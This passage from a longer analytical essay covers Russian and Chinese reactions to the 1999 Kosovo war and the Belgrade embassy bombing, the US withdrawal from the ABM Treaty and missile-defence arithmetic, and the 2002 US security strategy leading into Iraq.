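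| May 1999 | 32 | 54 |
| August 1999 | 49 | 33 |
| September 1999 | 60 | 25 |
| December 1999 | 60 | 28 |
| February 2000 | 67 | 22 |

NATO enlargement had barely changed the share of Russians who liked the United States, though the share who disliked it had grown. The bombing cut the favourable share by more than half in five months. Eight months after the bombing stopped, opinion had returned to its earlier level. America was no less powerful in February 2000 than in May 1999, so its power can hardly explain these swings, though Kristol and Kagan's theory would require it to.

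The pollster Yuri Levada thought propaganda had inflamed a real reaction. But his *After the Thaw* (2001) reports that in August 1999 only 17 per cent of Russians thought relations might return to those of the Cold War, while 52 per cent expected them to recover. Some suspicion lasted. In 1994, 42 per cent agreed that Russia always aroused hostile feelings in other states, and by April 2000, 66 per cent did. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Evolution of Anti-Americanism in Russia* (2015) describes Kosovo as the first of four bursts of anti-American feeling and says it shaped how Russians understood later American wars.

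Putin signed the new security concept in January 2000, when most Russians liked the United States again, so popular anger does not explain it well. Putin had not given up on the West either. In February, while his generals planned to deter NATO, he received its secretary general in Moscow and began to restore the contacts that Yeltsin had cut.

### The precedent in Russian hands

Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, and the United States and most members of the European Union recognised it without a new Security Council resolution. Russia called this illegal. That August it went to war with Georgia, said it was saving the South Ossetians from genocide, and recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent states, citing Kosovo as one of its arguments. Putin cited the Kosovo precedent again when he annexed Crimea in March 2014. The comparison was poor, because nobody had driven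 hundreds of thousands of Crimeans from their homes and no NATO country had annexed Kosovo.

A government that believed in the Charter as Russian diplomats described it in 1999 would not have done these things. But Yeltsin had not relied on the Charter when he pleaded with Clinton on the first day of the war. His complaint, like much of Arbatov's, was that the United States had used force over Russia's objections and shown that they did not count. Someone with that grievance could want the same freedom of action for Russia and take it once Russia was strong enough, so the later wars are weak evidence that the alarm of 1999 was insincere. Better evidence on whether it was sincere dates from 1999 itself, when Russia's Security Council, which Putin ran, set the military to work on deterring a war like NATO's.

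## The Belgrade embassy bombing and the Chinese debate of 1999

For the first six weeks of the Kosovo war, Chinese officials treated it mainly as Russia's problem. They condemned the bombing and voted with Russia at the Security Council. Primakov had turned his plane round over the Atlantic, but the Chinese premier, Zhu Rongji, still flew to Washington in April because he wanted American support for China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Indian diplomat Rath notes in *China and Kosovo* that Zhu's page-long interview with the Wall Street Journal had only four lines on the war. Just before midnight on 7 May, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

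### How the embassy became a target

The B-2, which had flown from Missouri, dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than twenty embassy staff. American officials immediately called the bombing an accident, but their explanation changed. On 10 May the defence secretary, William Cohen, blamed "an outdated map", according to the Pentagon's *Cohen Briefing on Chinese Embassy Bombing*. In mid-June Clinton sent Thomas Pickering, the former ambassador in Moscow, to give the Chinese government a full explanation. In his presentation, published as *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), Pickering said that the map was only part of the problem and admitted that some early American statements had been "confused and contradictory".

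The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of the Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies. The CIA had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a guided bomb needs coordinates, and none of the CIA's three maps showed the building. An intelligence officer marked two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile away, whose addresses the officer knew, and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer wrongly assumed that the house numbers there ran in the same sequence. Soldiers use this method to find their rough position on the ground. Here it led the officer to a building about 300 metres from the right one.

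The checks then failed. American databases still placed the Chinese embassy at its old address, about four miles away, although it had moved in 1996, American diplomats had visited the new building, and the phone book listed its new address. Reviewers at the American military's European Command compared the coordinates with a database into which analysts had just entered the same coordinates, so the two matched.

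One intelligence officer doubted that the targeted building was the supply agency, though he did not suspect that it was an embassy. He remembered that the agency was a block away, and on 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples. Tenet (1999), in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, told Congress that the officer then left for a training course, came back on the afternoon of 7 May to find the building on that night's target list, and got through to Naples when the bomber was already on its way.

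### Why few Chinese believed it

The Security Council met at China's request about ten hours after the bombs fell. The Chinese ambassador read a government statement that NATO had "flagrantly attacked" the embassy, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest Over Attack* (1999). Chinese officials thus implied that the attack was deliberate before anyone could have investigated it.

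After Pickering's visit, Chinese officials gave reasons for doubting that the bombing was a mistake. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists five: the Americans must have known where the embassy was; they knew the layout of the foreign missions in Belgrade; it made no sense for them to find a bombing target with an infantry technique; they updated their databases often; and it was "inconceivable" that every review had missed the mistake. All five rest on the assumption that the United States was too competent to make such an error, and none concerns American motives. Zhang Zhaozhong, a professor at China's National Defence University, asked why the Americans had current maps for their other targets and an old one for the embassy. Perry quotes him in *Operation Allied Force*, in a survey of Chinese military writing on the war.

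The more competent people think a state is, the less they believe in its accidents. This isn't a peculiarly Chinese error, and a little arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. The numbers here are again invented. Suppose a Chinese official rather trusts the United States, and puts the chance that it would bomb the embassy on purpose during the war at only 1 per cent. If it tried, it would certainly succeed. Suppose the official also thinks that American targeting is clumsy, with a 5 per cent chance of hitting the embassy by mistake. After the bombing, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it was deliberate at:

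0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

Now suppose the official thinks American targeting is superb, with a chance of only one in a thousand of making this mistake:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

The official had the same trust in American goodwill both times. Admiration for American skill raised the suspicion from 17 per cent to 91.

Pickering argued mainly about motive. He said Clinton had defended good relations with China against loud criticism at home and needed China's help at the Security Council to end the war. These are good arguments, but they affect only the 1 per cent. Even if Pickering had persuaded the official to cut it to a tenth of 1 per cent, the chance of a deliberate attack would still have been about even. The arguments also did not address the most common Chinese theories, which did not blame Clinton. In a 2002 survey of 28 Chinese security experts, 16 thought the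 bombing was intentional, and 14 of them did not suspect the president.

The American explanation had to show that the United States could make a stupid mistake. Pickering's humiliating details about house numbers were the right kind of evidence, but the government under suspicion provided them almost six weeks after the bombing, having first told a different story. The Chinese critics also confused a bomb's accuracy in hitting its coordinates with the accuracy of the coordinates themselves. A satellite-guided bomb lands within about 13 metres of its coordinates, whether or not they are right. When someone has chosen the wrong building, this precision makes the strike look intentional, because all the bombs hit that building and spare its neighbours. American officials had done a good deal to create what Tenet described to Congress as "the impression that sensitive sites can be safe" in a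 war zone, which he attributed to American precision.

Some Western journalists also thought the attack was deliberate. That autumn The Observer, a British newspaper, reported that the Americans had bombed the embassy because it was relaying radio messages for Serbian forces. The American and British governments denied it. War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade* (2019) compares the rival accounts and leaves the question open. It notes that NATO attacked more than 900 sites and that the CIA chose only this one. That looks suspicious, but it also helps explain the mistake, since by Tenet's account the agency had never put together a target file alone and had no procedures for doing so. An accident seems much more likely. It would explain the officer's telephone calls, and a deliberate strike would have endangered the diplomacy that Clinton needed. But Chinese officials could not independently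 check the American inquiry.

China demanded an apology, an investigation, publication of its results, and severe punishment of those responsible. Clinton apologised publicly on 10 May and by telephone on 14 May. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, calling the payment *ex gratia*, meaning that it admitted no legal duty to pay. In December it agreed to pay another $28 million for the building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American missions. The American payments could not settle whether the bombing was deliberate, because an honest government and one hiding a deliberate attack would both have made them. Punishment might have been more convincing. In April 2000 American officials told Beijing that they had disciplined eight CIA officers and dismissed one of them. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesman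 on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) treated this as another inadequate explanation.

### Three days of meetings

Jiang Zemin did not take a call from Clinton until 14 May. The Congressional Research Service recorded that an American assistant secretary of state complained to the Senate about the "inexplicable delay". China's leaders had probably not yet agreed on what to say. *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith 1999) describes three days of intensive meetings, during which people in Beijing joked about calling the police to report Jiang, Zhu and Li Peng, the former premier, as missing persons. Retired officers complained that Mao would never have stood for it.

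At an emergency meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, Jiang said that if Mao and Zhou Enlai had not given China nuclear weapons and satellites, "I fear we would have been attacked earlier on." His remark supports T. V. Paul's view that the other powers relied on their nuclear weapons more than on American good intentions. But critics in the Party were accusing Jiang of being soft on the United States, so he had reason to sound tough in front of colleagues.

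The leaders came out of these meetings determined to keep the relationship. Fewsmith reports that the top leaders apparently believed the bombing was an accident, or at least not a policy of Clinton or his chief advisers. Many other senior officials thought that Washington was testing China's resolve, or that lower-level anti-Chinese officials had arranged the attack. Fewsmith does not say how he knows what the top leaders thought, and Perry doubted that any outsider could tell. Rath cites a Hong Kong magazine's report that Jiang told an internal meeting that the wolf was going to attack, but that China "must dance with the wolf". Even if the report is accurate, Jiang could have thought the United States was dangerous and still believed the bombing was a blunder.

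If Fewsmith is right, China's leaders publicly rejected an explanation that they privately found plausible. They had reason to, because the crowds might have turned on a government that seemed ready to forgive the Americans. Two weeks before the bombing, more than 10,000 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, had surprised the leaders with a silent protest outside their compound, and the tenth anniversary of the Tiananmen killings was less than a month away.

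The protesters had official help. The diplomat Paul Blackburn recalled in an interview with ADST, an oral-history group, that on the morning after the bombing the security officer at the American embassy in Beijing told colleagues to expect a demonstration that afternoon. The organisers provided buses, though thousands of people came on their own. More than 100,000 demonstrators filled Beijing's diplomatic quarter, and some stoned the embassy. In Chengdu, protesters set fire to the American consul's residence. Hu Jintao, the vice-president, promised on television that the government would support "all lawful activities of protest", in the words of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*.

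On 11 May state television showed Clinton's apology for the first time, and the police stopped letting people carry stones. According to the Asia Society, Zhu had urged moderation because he thought stability mattered more than vengeance. The government suspended talks with the United States on military matters, arms control and human rights, but kept its ambassador in Washington.

### What Chinese writers thought the war was for

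Few Chinese commentators accepted that NATO was fighting to protect the Kosovo Albanians, partly because Chinese news reports had played down Serbian abuses from the beginning, as Rath found. A reader who knew nothing of the expulsions would need another explanation for the war, and Chinese writers offered several.

Most of them thought Yugoslavia was the last obstacle to NATO's eastward expansion, and the army's newspaper wrote that defeating it would "further narrow Russia's strategic space". Others thought the Americans wanted a route for Caspian oil. Cheng Guangzhong of the Academy of Military Sciences, whom Perry quotes, compared the United States to a python that coils round the world so that no other country can stand up to it. He thought a weaker Russia and a larger NATO would free the Americans to turn to the Pacific, and so he saw Kosovo as a first move in a possible war with China.

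Perry calls such views "darkly suspicious – even paranoid". They were a poor explanation of why NATO went to war. They fitted the older Chinese belief in a single American plan for domination, and ignored the possible roles of confused decision-making and Western leaders' shame at having done too little in Bosnia.

Chinese writers had better grounds for worrying about the precedent. They called the Albanian guerrillas "splittists", the term Chinese officials also use for supporters of independence for Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan. If NATO's justification for the war applied generally, sovereignty over Tibet would not protect China from an intervention there. In 1998 a researcher at a Beijing institute had already warned that the United States might respond to turmoil in Tibet or Xinjiang by declaring a no-fly zone, as it had in Iraq.

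Taiwan was the most dangerous case, because it had its own government, its own army and American support. According to Finkelstein's *China Reconsiders Its National Security*, the war persuaded most Chinese security analysts that the United States would fight if China used force against the island.

Sincere motives on NATO's part would not have reassured China. A purely humanitarian alliance might be more likely to intervene in Tibet than a self-interested one, which would have little to gain there. Some Chinese officials took reassurance from their own country's strength. Rath reports that they expected the West, after Korea and Vietnam, to think twice before intervening near China. Several Chinese journalists similarly concluded that NATO would have left Yugoslavia alone if Yugoslavia had possessed nuclear weapons.

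### Peace and development

In the mid-1980s Deng Xiaoping had judged that "peace and development" was the trend of the times, and much of Chinese policy rested on that judgment. If no great war was coming, China could put economic growth first, open itself to foreign trade and give the armed forces lower priority. From March until at least September 1999, officials and scholars argued in the press and inside the government over whether Deng was still right. Finkelstein, in a December 2000 study, calls the debate the first serious challenge to Deng's assessment since 1985.

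The debate began with the Kosovo war, six weeks before the embassy bombing. Participants asked whether the world was still moving towards peace and towards several centres of power, whether American strength was really declining, whether China's foreign policy was working, and whether China was spending enough on defence. Critics thought Kosovo had exposed Deng's view as complacent and wanted much higher military spending. Its defenders repeated the economic case for avoiding confrontation with the West.

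Finkelstein found that these camps cut across institutions. People inside the same ministry disagreed, and allies on one question disagreed on another. He warned Western analysts against labelling whole Chinese bureaucracies "hard line" or "reform minded". Fewsmith's account of the WTO quarrel is consistent with this, since prominent intellectuals joined the old Party officials who opposed the deal.

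The leadership answered with a formula, the "Three No Changes and Three New Changes". Three things had not changed: peace and development were still the trend and the world was still becoming multipolar; economic globalisation was still advancing; and international tension was still, on the whole, relaxing. The three new changes were that "hegemonism and power politics" were on the rise, military intervention was becoming more common, and the gap between rich and poor countries was growing. Deng's line survived, and with it the case for economic reform and joining the WTO. But the leadership now thought that its published assessment of July 1998 had been too optimistic, and it issued a more pessimistic one in October 2000.

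Chinese analysts also gave up the forecast of American decline, which some specialists had already questioned by 1997. After the debate they expected the United States to remain the only superpower for another 15 to 20 years, if not longer.

The war raised Chinese estimates of American strength and lowered Chinese opinion of American intentions at the same time, so 1999 is a less clean test of Kristol and Kagan's claim that resentment follows power. Still, the three new points are mostly about what the United States had done. And the public fury came after the embassy bombing, although the Chinese had already been watching American precision weapons on the news for six weeks.

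### More weapons and more trade

Officers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had started to study the air campaign in detail before the bombing, the South China Morning Post reported in *Nato's war speeds PLA's pace of change*. After the 1991 Gulf War, PLA planners had prepared to fight off large American ground forces, but now they expected long-range strikes by missiles and aircraft. The articles that Perry collected, several of which date from April, the month before the bombing, recommend mobile air defences, decoys, deep shelters and attacks on computer networks.

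The embassy bombing added urgency to China's military planning, and the PLA strengthened its air defences, developed cyberwarfare and anti-satellite weapons, and reconsidered its nuclear policy. These were sensible choices for a country that feared the kind of war Yugoslavia had just lost, in which the attacker depended on satellites and computer networks. Unlike Russia's generals, the Chinese did not respond by threatening to use nuclear weapons first.

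The events of 1999 changed the pace of China's military modernisation more than its direction. Fravel, who studies Chinese military strategy, counts three major changes in it since 1949, in 1956, 1980 and 1993, so 1999 did not produce a fourth. The official defence budget had already been growing by 12 or 13 per cent a year, and in 1998 the leadership had ordered the army to give up its businesses, for which it would want compensation. Finkelstein expected Kosovo and Taiwan to add a few percentage points a year, but did not expect defence to overtake the economy as a priority. In the South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a 'wake-up' call* (2024), observers describe the air strike as a catalyst for military modernisation, which seems about right.

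Meanwhile China kept trying to join the WTO, although Clinton had made this harder. According to Chinese sources Fewsmith cites, Clinton wrote to Jiang three times between November 1998 and February 1999 to urge a quick agreement. Jiang's government responded with large concessions, which Zhu brought to Washington in April. Clinton's domestic advisers feared that Congress would reject a deal, and on their advice he turned it down. American officials then published 17 pages of China's concessions on the internet. Critics in China called Zhu a traitor, and the bombing a month later gave them more grounds for criticism.

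Clinton realised his mistake within days and promised Zhu that he would get China into the WTO by the end of the year. The two governments signed their agreement on 15 November 1999, six months after the bombing, though China did not join until 2001. China's leaders were prepared to tie their economy more closely to America's while arming against American bombers.

### Settled hostility?

On 11 May, four days after the bombing, Robert Kagan offered a simpler explanation. In *China's No.1 Enemy* (Kagan, 1999), he argued that the crisis had revealed that Chinese leaders saw the United States as their enemy. In his view, a friendly government would have tried to limit the damage after an obvious accident, but China's had bused students to the US embassy, kept NATO's apologies out of the press and whipped up "anti-American hysteria". Kagan added that the propaganda had begun weeks before the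 bombing, with old films about the Korean War. The Heritage Foundation's *Beijing Hardliners Gain Stronger Hand* (1999) likewise concluded that hardliners in the Politburo "now call the shots".

Kagan had most of his facts right. There were buses, and the Chinese public did not see Clinton's apology until the day Kagan's article appeared. But the suspicion was older than the bombing. Finkelstein attributes much of the 1999 debate to "long-simmering" worries about American intentions. The National Intelligence Council's *Recent Chinese Leadership Priorities and Their Implications for the United States* (1999) reports that American specialists who met that June thought Kosovo had reinforced an anxiety already growing among Chinese leaders.

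But the propaganda is weak evidence of what the leaders believed, because they had domestic reasons for it and may not have believed it themselves. They also toned it down within days, when the protests threatened to get out of hand. If they had long since decided to treat the United States as the enemy, they would hardly have needed to argue for months over whether peace was still the trend, and they probably would not have reaffirmed that it was. Nor would Zhu have gone to Washington in April, two weeks into a war that his government condemned, with the most generous trade offer China had ever made.

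The Los Angeles Times' *More Than Bombing Roils the Waters of U.S.-Sino Relations* fits the later evidence better than Kagan's article, published the same day. It argued that the bombing had vindicated Chinese leaders who already thought the worst of American intentions, and would make concessions harder for Jiang and Zhu. On this view, the leadership was divided, and American conduct could strengthen either side.

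Kagan agreed with the suspicious side on the main point, writing that Chinese leaders were right to see the United States as the chief obstacle to taking Taiwan and dominating East Asia. Even a perfect explanation of the bombing would not have removed that conflict of interests. But the conflict did not stop Jiang from signing the WTO agreement in November, when most of his officials probably still believed that the Americans had bombed the embassy on purpose.

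## The end of the ABM Treaty: a binding restraint given up

Clinton gave Yeltsin most of his assurances about NATO in conversation or in letters, and the Founding Act was not legally binding. On missile defence, however, Moscow had a binding treaty, ratified and in force since 1972. The United States withdrew from it in June 2002, after giving the notice the treaty required.

### What the treaty limited

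An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming nuclear missiles or their warheads. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build one that covered their whole territory. Each could defend two small areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose its missile base at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The treaty also barred both countries from developing or testing interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space, and from supplying ABM systems to other countries.

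Nixon and Brezhnev expected the limits to slow the race in offensive missiles as well, because a country that is sure its missiles will get through needs fewer of them. The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to state its reasons, but no one else had to agree with them.

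### Why a shield can look like part of an attack

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. A government will not strike first if it expects the other side to have enough weapons left to strike back. A missile defense that is far too weak to stop a full attack may still stop the few missiles left after a successful first strike, so it is most useful to the country that strikes first.

In a hypothetical example, one country has 100 warheads that can reach the United States and another has 2,000. An American first strike would destroy 90 per cent of either arsenal, and an American shield could stop 20 warheads.

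| | Small arsenal | Large arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads before the strike | 100 | 2,000 |
| Warheads that survive it | 10 | 200 |
| Warheads that then get past the shield | 0 | 180 |
| Arsenal needed to restore the original retaliation | 300 | 2,200 |

The shield would stop all the warheads the small country fired in retaliation and a tenth of the large country's. But if the small country fired first, 80 of its 100 warheads would land. Its generals would therefore doubt that the Americans had built the shield only to protect themselves from attack.

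The last row follows from a formula. If *N* is the number of warheads, *s* the share that survives and *k* the number the shield can stop, then *sN* − *k* warheads get through, or none if the result is negative. To make up for the shield, a country must add *k* ÷ *s* warheads, which here is 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200. Both countries need 200 more, which would triple the small country's arsenal but enlarge the other's by only a tenth. If the small country instead hid its missiles well enough for 30 per cent to survive, it would need no new warheads.

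These assumptions favor the attacker, and no sane president would rely on them. But the weaker side's planners cannot count on the shield failing or staying small. A shield that could stop 200 warheads would stop the large country's retaliation too. The treaty mattered to Moscow mainly because it ruled out that kind of growth.

China had not signed the treaty but benefited from it more than Russia did. IEER's *A Chinese Perspective on National Missile Defense* states that the United States began an earlier system, Sentinel, in 1967 to defend against China's first few nuclear weapons. In May 2001 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in *China Willing to Negotiate with US on TMD, NMD* (2001), said American plans would ruin the strategic balance and "lead to another arms race".

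### The withdrawal

Clinton had tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited national missile defence, but Russia refused any changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002). By 2001 the positions had shifted. Vladimir Putin told the Financial Times that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but the Americans would discuss only a joint withdrawal. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, largely confirmed this. Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* quotes him as saying the two sides had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way to withdraw jointly.

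George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. In his *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), he said the treaty hindered defence against "terrorist or rogue state missile attacks" and that leaving it would not undermine Russian security. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, said the missile defence system was not directed at Russia or China.

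Putin replied the same day, in his *response to the U.S. decision to withdraw from the ABM treaty* (2001), that the Americans were within their rights but had made a mistake. He said the decision did not threaten Russia, which "unlike other nuclear powers" had long been able to penetrate missile defences. That was plausible for an arsenal as large as Russia's, but it would not have reassured China, whose arsenal was much smaller. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed his statement and agreed that the decision did not threaten Russia.

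Putin had reasons to respond mildly, since he was cooperating with Washington after the attacks of September 2001 and wanted a new council with NATO and a treaty on nuclear cuts. Earlier that year, he and his officials had warned that a unilateral withdrawal could lead to the collapse of more than 30 other agreements. Sergei Ivanov, by then the defence minister, still asked why other countries should keep their agreements if one country did not.

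China said even less, although it had more to lose. An article in Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine, attributes China's muted response to American reassurance. Chinese strategists had told the Americans earlier in 2001 what would make the shield easier to accept, and the Bush administration had done some of it. Above all, Beijing did not want Washington to name China as the reason for the shield. The reassurance therefore worked in the short run, at least on what Chinese officials said in public.

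When the treaty lapsed in June 2002, one Russian official, quoted by the environmental group Bellona (2002), said the American missile defense system existed "in virtual space, not in reality" and needed no retaliation. The next day Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have cut each country to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls the announcement "more symbolic than substantive", since the agreement had never taken effect. Abandoning START II also suited Russia, because multiple warheads were a cheap way to keep up with the Americans, and under the agreement Russia would have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles to replace them.

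Bush and Putin had already signed the Moscow Treaty in May, which committed each country to fewer than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The Russian parliament said the new treaty helped to "limit the damage" from the withdrawal, according to STAR Site, a Russian arms-control website.

### Was the treaty obsolete?

Bush argued that the treaty came from a hostility that had ended with the Soviet Union, and that small states with missiles were now the greater danger. Senators Joseph Biden and Carl Levin answered that the Joint Chiefs of Staff rated a long-range missile attack the least likely threat to the United States. Biden doubted that this threat jeopardized the country's supreme interests, which was the treaty's condition for withdrawal. Putin told the Financial Times that rogue states did not have strategic missiles and probably never would. North Korea proved him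 wrong when it tested intercontinental missiles in 2017, and Bush's argument looks better now than it did in 2001.

American officials were also right that their interceptors could not stop a Russian attack. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at a single site. This small number was better evidence of limited aims than anything Powell said, since a government trying to disarm Russia would have needed far more.

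But the number described the shield at the time, while the treaty had also restricted what any future president could build. An amended treaty with a higher ceiling might have allowed a defence against North Korea and still protected Russia and China from a much larger one. Bush might have failed to get such a deal, since Moscow had turned down changes under Clinton. By his own account, though, Rumsfeld spent the year trying to leave the treaty. Many in the Bush administration disliked arms control on principle, which is a fairly innocent explanation, but a suspicious Russian could reasonably ask why the United States wanted no ceiling at all.

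### Putin's weapons

Putin gave his fuller answer on 1 March 2018, in an address to parliament shortly before a presidential election. He presented several new nuclear weapons and said Russia was building them in response to the American withdrawal and the defences that followed. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* lists the Sarmat, a heavy missile with multiple warheads; a nuclear-powered cruise missile; an undersea drone; and two hypersonic weapons, the Kinzhal missile and the Avangard glide vehicle. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* describes one of his videos, in which the Sarmat flies over the South Pole to avoid American defences.

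In RFE/RL's annotated transcript, *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, Putin argued that if Russia did nothing while the number of interceptors kept growing, its nuclear forces would face "complete devaluation". This fits what he had said in 2001, when there was hardly any shield and he was confident that Russian missiles could get through it. He also complained that the Americans had thought Russia too weak to recover, and so saw "no point in reckoning with Russia's opinion". Russians had made much the same complaint over Kosovo.

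His history was selective. He said Washington had rejected every Russian proposal for cooperation. RFE/RL points out that Moscow had not expected anything to come of its best-known proposal, a 2007 offer of a joint system in Azerbaijan. It also notes that in 2016 the American ambassador said the Russians had walked out of talks on ways to build confidence.

The withdrawal did not set off a numerical arms race with Russia. The two countries agreed on further cuts in the New START treaty of 2010, and a few weeks before Putin's speech both declared that they were within its limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. This supports the view that missile defence does not cause arms races. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that holds this view, quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought the ABM Treaty had allowed the Soviet Union "a considerably larger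 number" of offensive weapons than it would otherwise have had. Moscow could spend the money it saved on defences on missiles. This is a good objection to the hope in 1972 that limiting defences would also limit offensive weapons, but it does not help a country whose entire retaliatory strike might be stopped by a missile shield.

The end of the treaty explains the kinds of weapon Russia built better than it explains how many. Russia would have needed the Sarmat anyway, to replace an ageing Soviet missile. The nuclear-powered cruise missile is harder to explain without the treaty's end. It is much slower than a ballistic missile and more dangerous to test, and its main advantage is that it can fly around defences. Russia has spent years on it, which suggests that some people in Moscow took American missile defences seriously, though prestige and the arms industry's desire for contracts may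 have helped.

The results are poor so far. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the Sarmat is more than eight years late and has failed most of its flight tests. The cruise missile flew a claimed 14,000 kilometres in October 2025 but is probably several years from service. The paper estimates Russia's total stockpile at about 4,400 warheads.

### China's silos

China's arsenal has grown much faster. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) now puts the number at about 620 and counts roughly 350 new missile silos, most of them in three desert fields that China began to build in 2020. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be well below the American total, although it reported slower production in 2024. China keeps nearly all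 its warheads in storage.

Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that the American withdrawal gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to speed up work on weapons that can evade or penetrate defences. The worked example shows why the incentive should have been stronger for China. But the timing fits badly, because China's surge in warheads came almost two decades after the withdrawal. In 1999, with the treaty still in force, American military intelligence projected that China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020, over twice as many as the Pentagon found that year. A shortage of material does not explain the delay, because China still had enough to double its stockpile in five years, despite having made little or no plutonium for weapons since the early 1990s.

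China had other reasons to expand its nuclear arsenal. Its planners worry that American nuclear or conventional weapons could destroy their missiles on the ground, so China put the new silo fields beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. It is also building early-warning systems that might let it launch before an attack arrives. Chinese military writers also give nuclear weapons a role in "strategic counterbalance", which may mean making up for weakness elsewhere. In the formula's terms, China is raising both *N* and *s*. It would have reason to raise both even without an American shield, but the shield increases the number it needs. The withdrawal therefore probably made the build-up larger, but does little to explain its timing.

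### Golden Dome

When the treaty lapsed in 2002, Bush said the United States would build defences against "limited missile attacks", according to the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002). In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered plans for a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to stop missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", where the peers are Russia and China. Powell's assurance described one administration's policy, and after the withdrawal no treaty stopped a later president from changing it.

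The Pentagon has started with a narrower system. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the general in charge said in September 2026 that the first stage, due in 2028, would protect against small hostile states and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage using newer technology should follow by 2035. The general puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system able to carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

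The Pentagon is also running a competition to build space-based interceptors, which the ABM Treaty had forbidden both countries even to test. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027. The Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi reported on 1 December that the Pentagon had excluded SpaceX and four other companies from parts of the competition (*Pentagon Excludes SpaceX from Golden Dome Interceptor Competition*, 2026).

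Lamb and Grego think Golden Dome cannot work against long-range missiles but will still make the United States less safe. They argue that rivals must plan for what a shield might become, so a programme this ambitious and well funded will lead them to add warheads long before anyone knows whether it works. Golden Dome gives China a reason to fill the silos it started digging in 2020, before Golden Dome existed. Russia could respond sooner by putting more warheads on its existing missiles. New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits how many warheads Russia may deploy.

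## Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011: war without a mandate and war beyond one

In September 2002, three months after the ABM Treaty lapsed, George W. Bush's White House published *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002), which explained when the United States would use force and how strong it meant to stay. In the preface, Bush promised not to use American strength for "unilateral advantage" and said he wanted a balance of power that favoured freedom. In a later chapter, his officials called for defences "beyond challenge" and forces strong enough to discourage rivals from arming in the hope of "surpassing, or equaling" American power. Russians and Chinese who spoke of a balance of power meant one in which another power could equal the United States.

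RFE/RL (2002) reported that the national security strategy George W. Bush signed that year was the first American strategy to rule out any challenge to the country's military superiority. Pentagon planners had written something close to it in 1992, but Bush's father disowned their draft.

Bush also claimed a wider right to strike first. Lawyers have long accepted pre-emption, which means striking when an attack is imminent, for example when an enemy army is massing on the border. Few lawyers think the UN Charter allows preventive war, which is war against a country that may become dangerous later. The White House used the word pre-emption but wanted to "adapt" the idea of an imminent threat, because terrorists and small hostile states could hide their weapons and attack without warning. The United States would therefore act "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where an attack would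 come. Hidden weapons were a real problem for the old rule. But the White House also warned other nations not to use pre-emption "as a pretext for aggression", without saying who would judge whether the United States was doing so itself.

Its officials wrote warmly about Russia, which they no longer regarded as an adversary, but noted that "lingering distrust of our motives" among the Russian elite was slowing improvement in relations. They also welcomed a strong China, but said it was following "an outdated path" by acquiring advanced weapons.

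### The second resolution

Bush first applied the new doctrine to Iraq, which he accused of hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Saddam Hussein a last chance to disarm and warned him of serious consequences. To win Russian, Chinese and French votes, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" for war. He added that the resolution would not stop the United States from defending itself if the Council failed to act.

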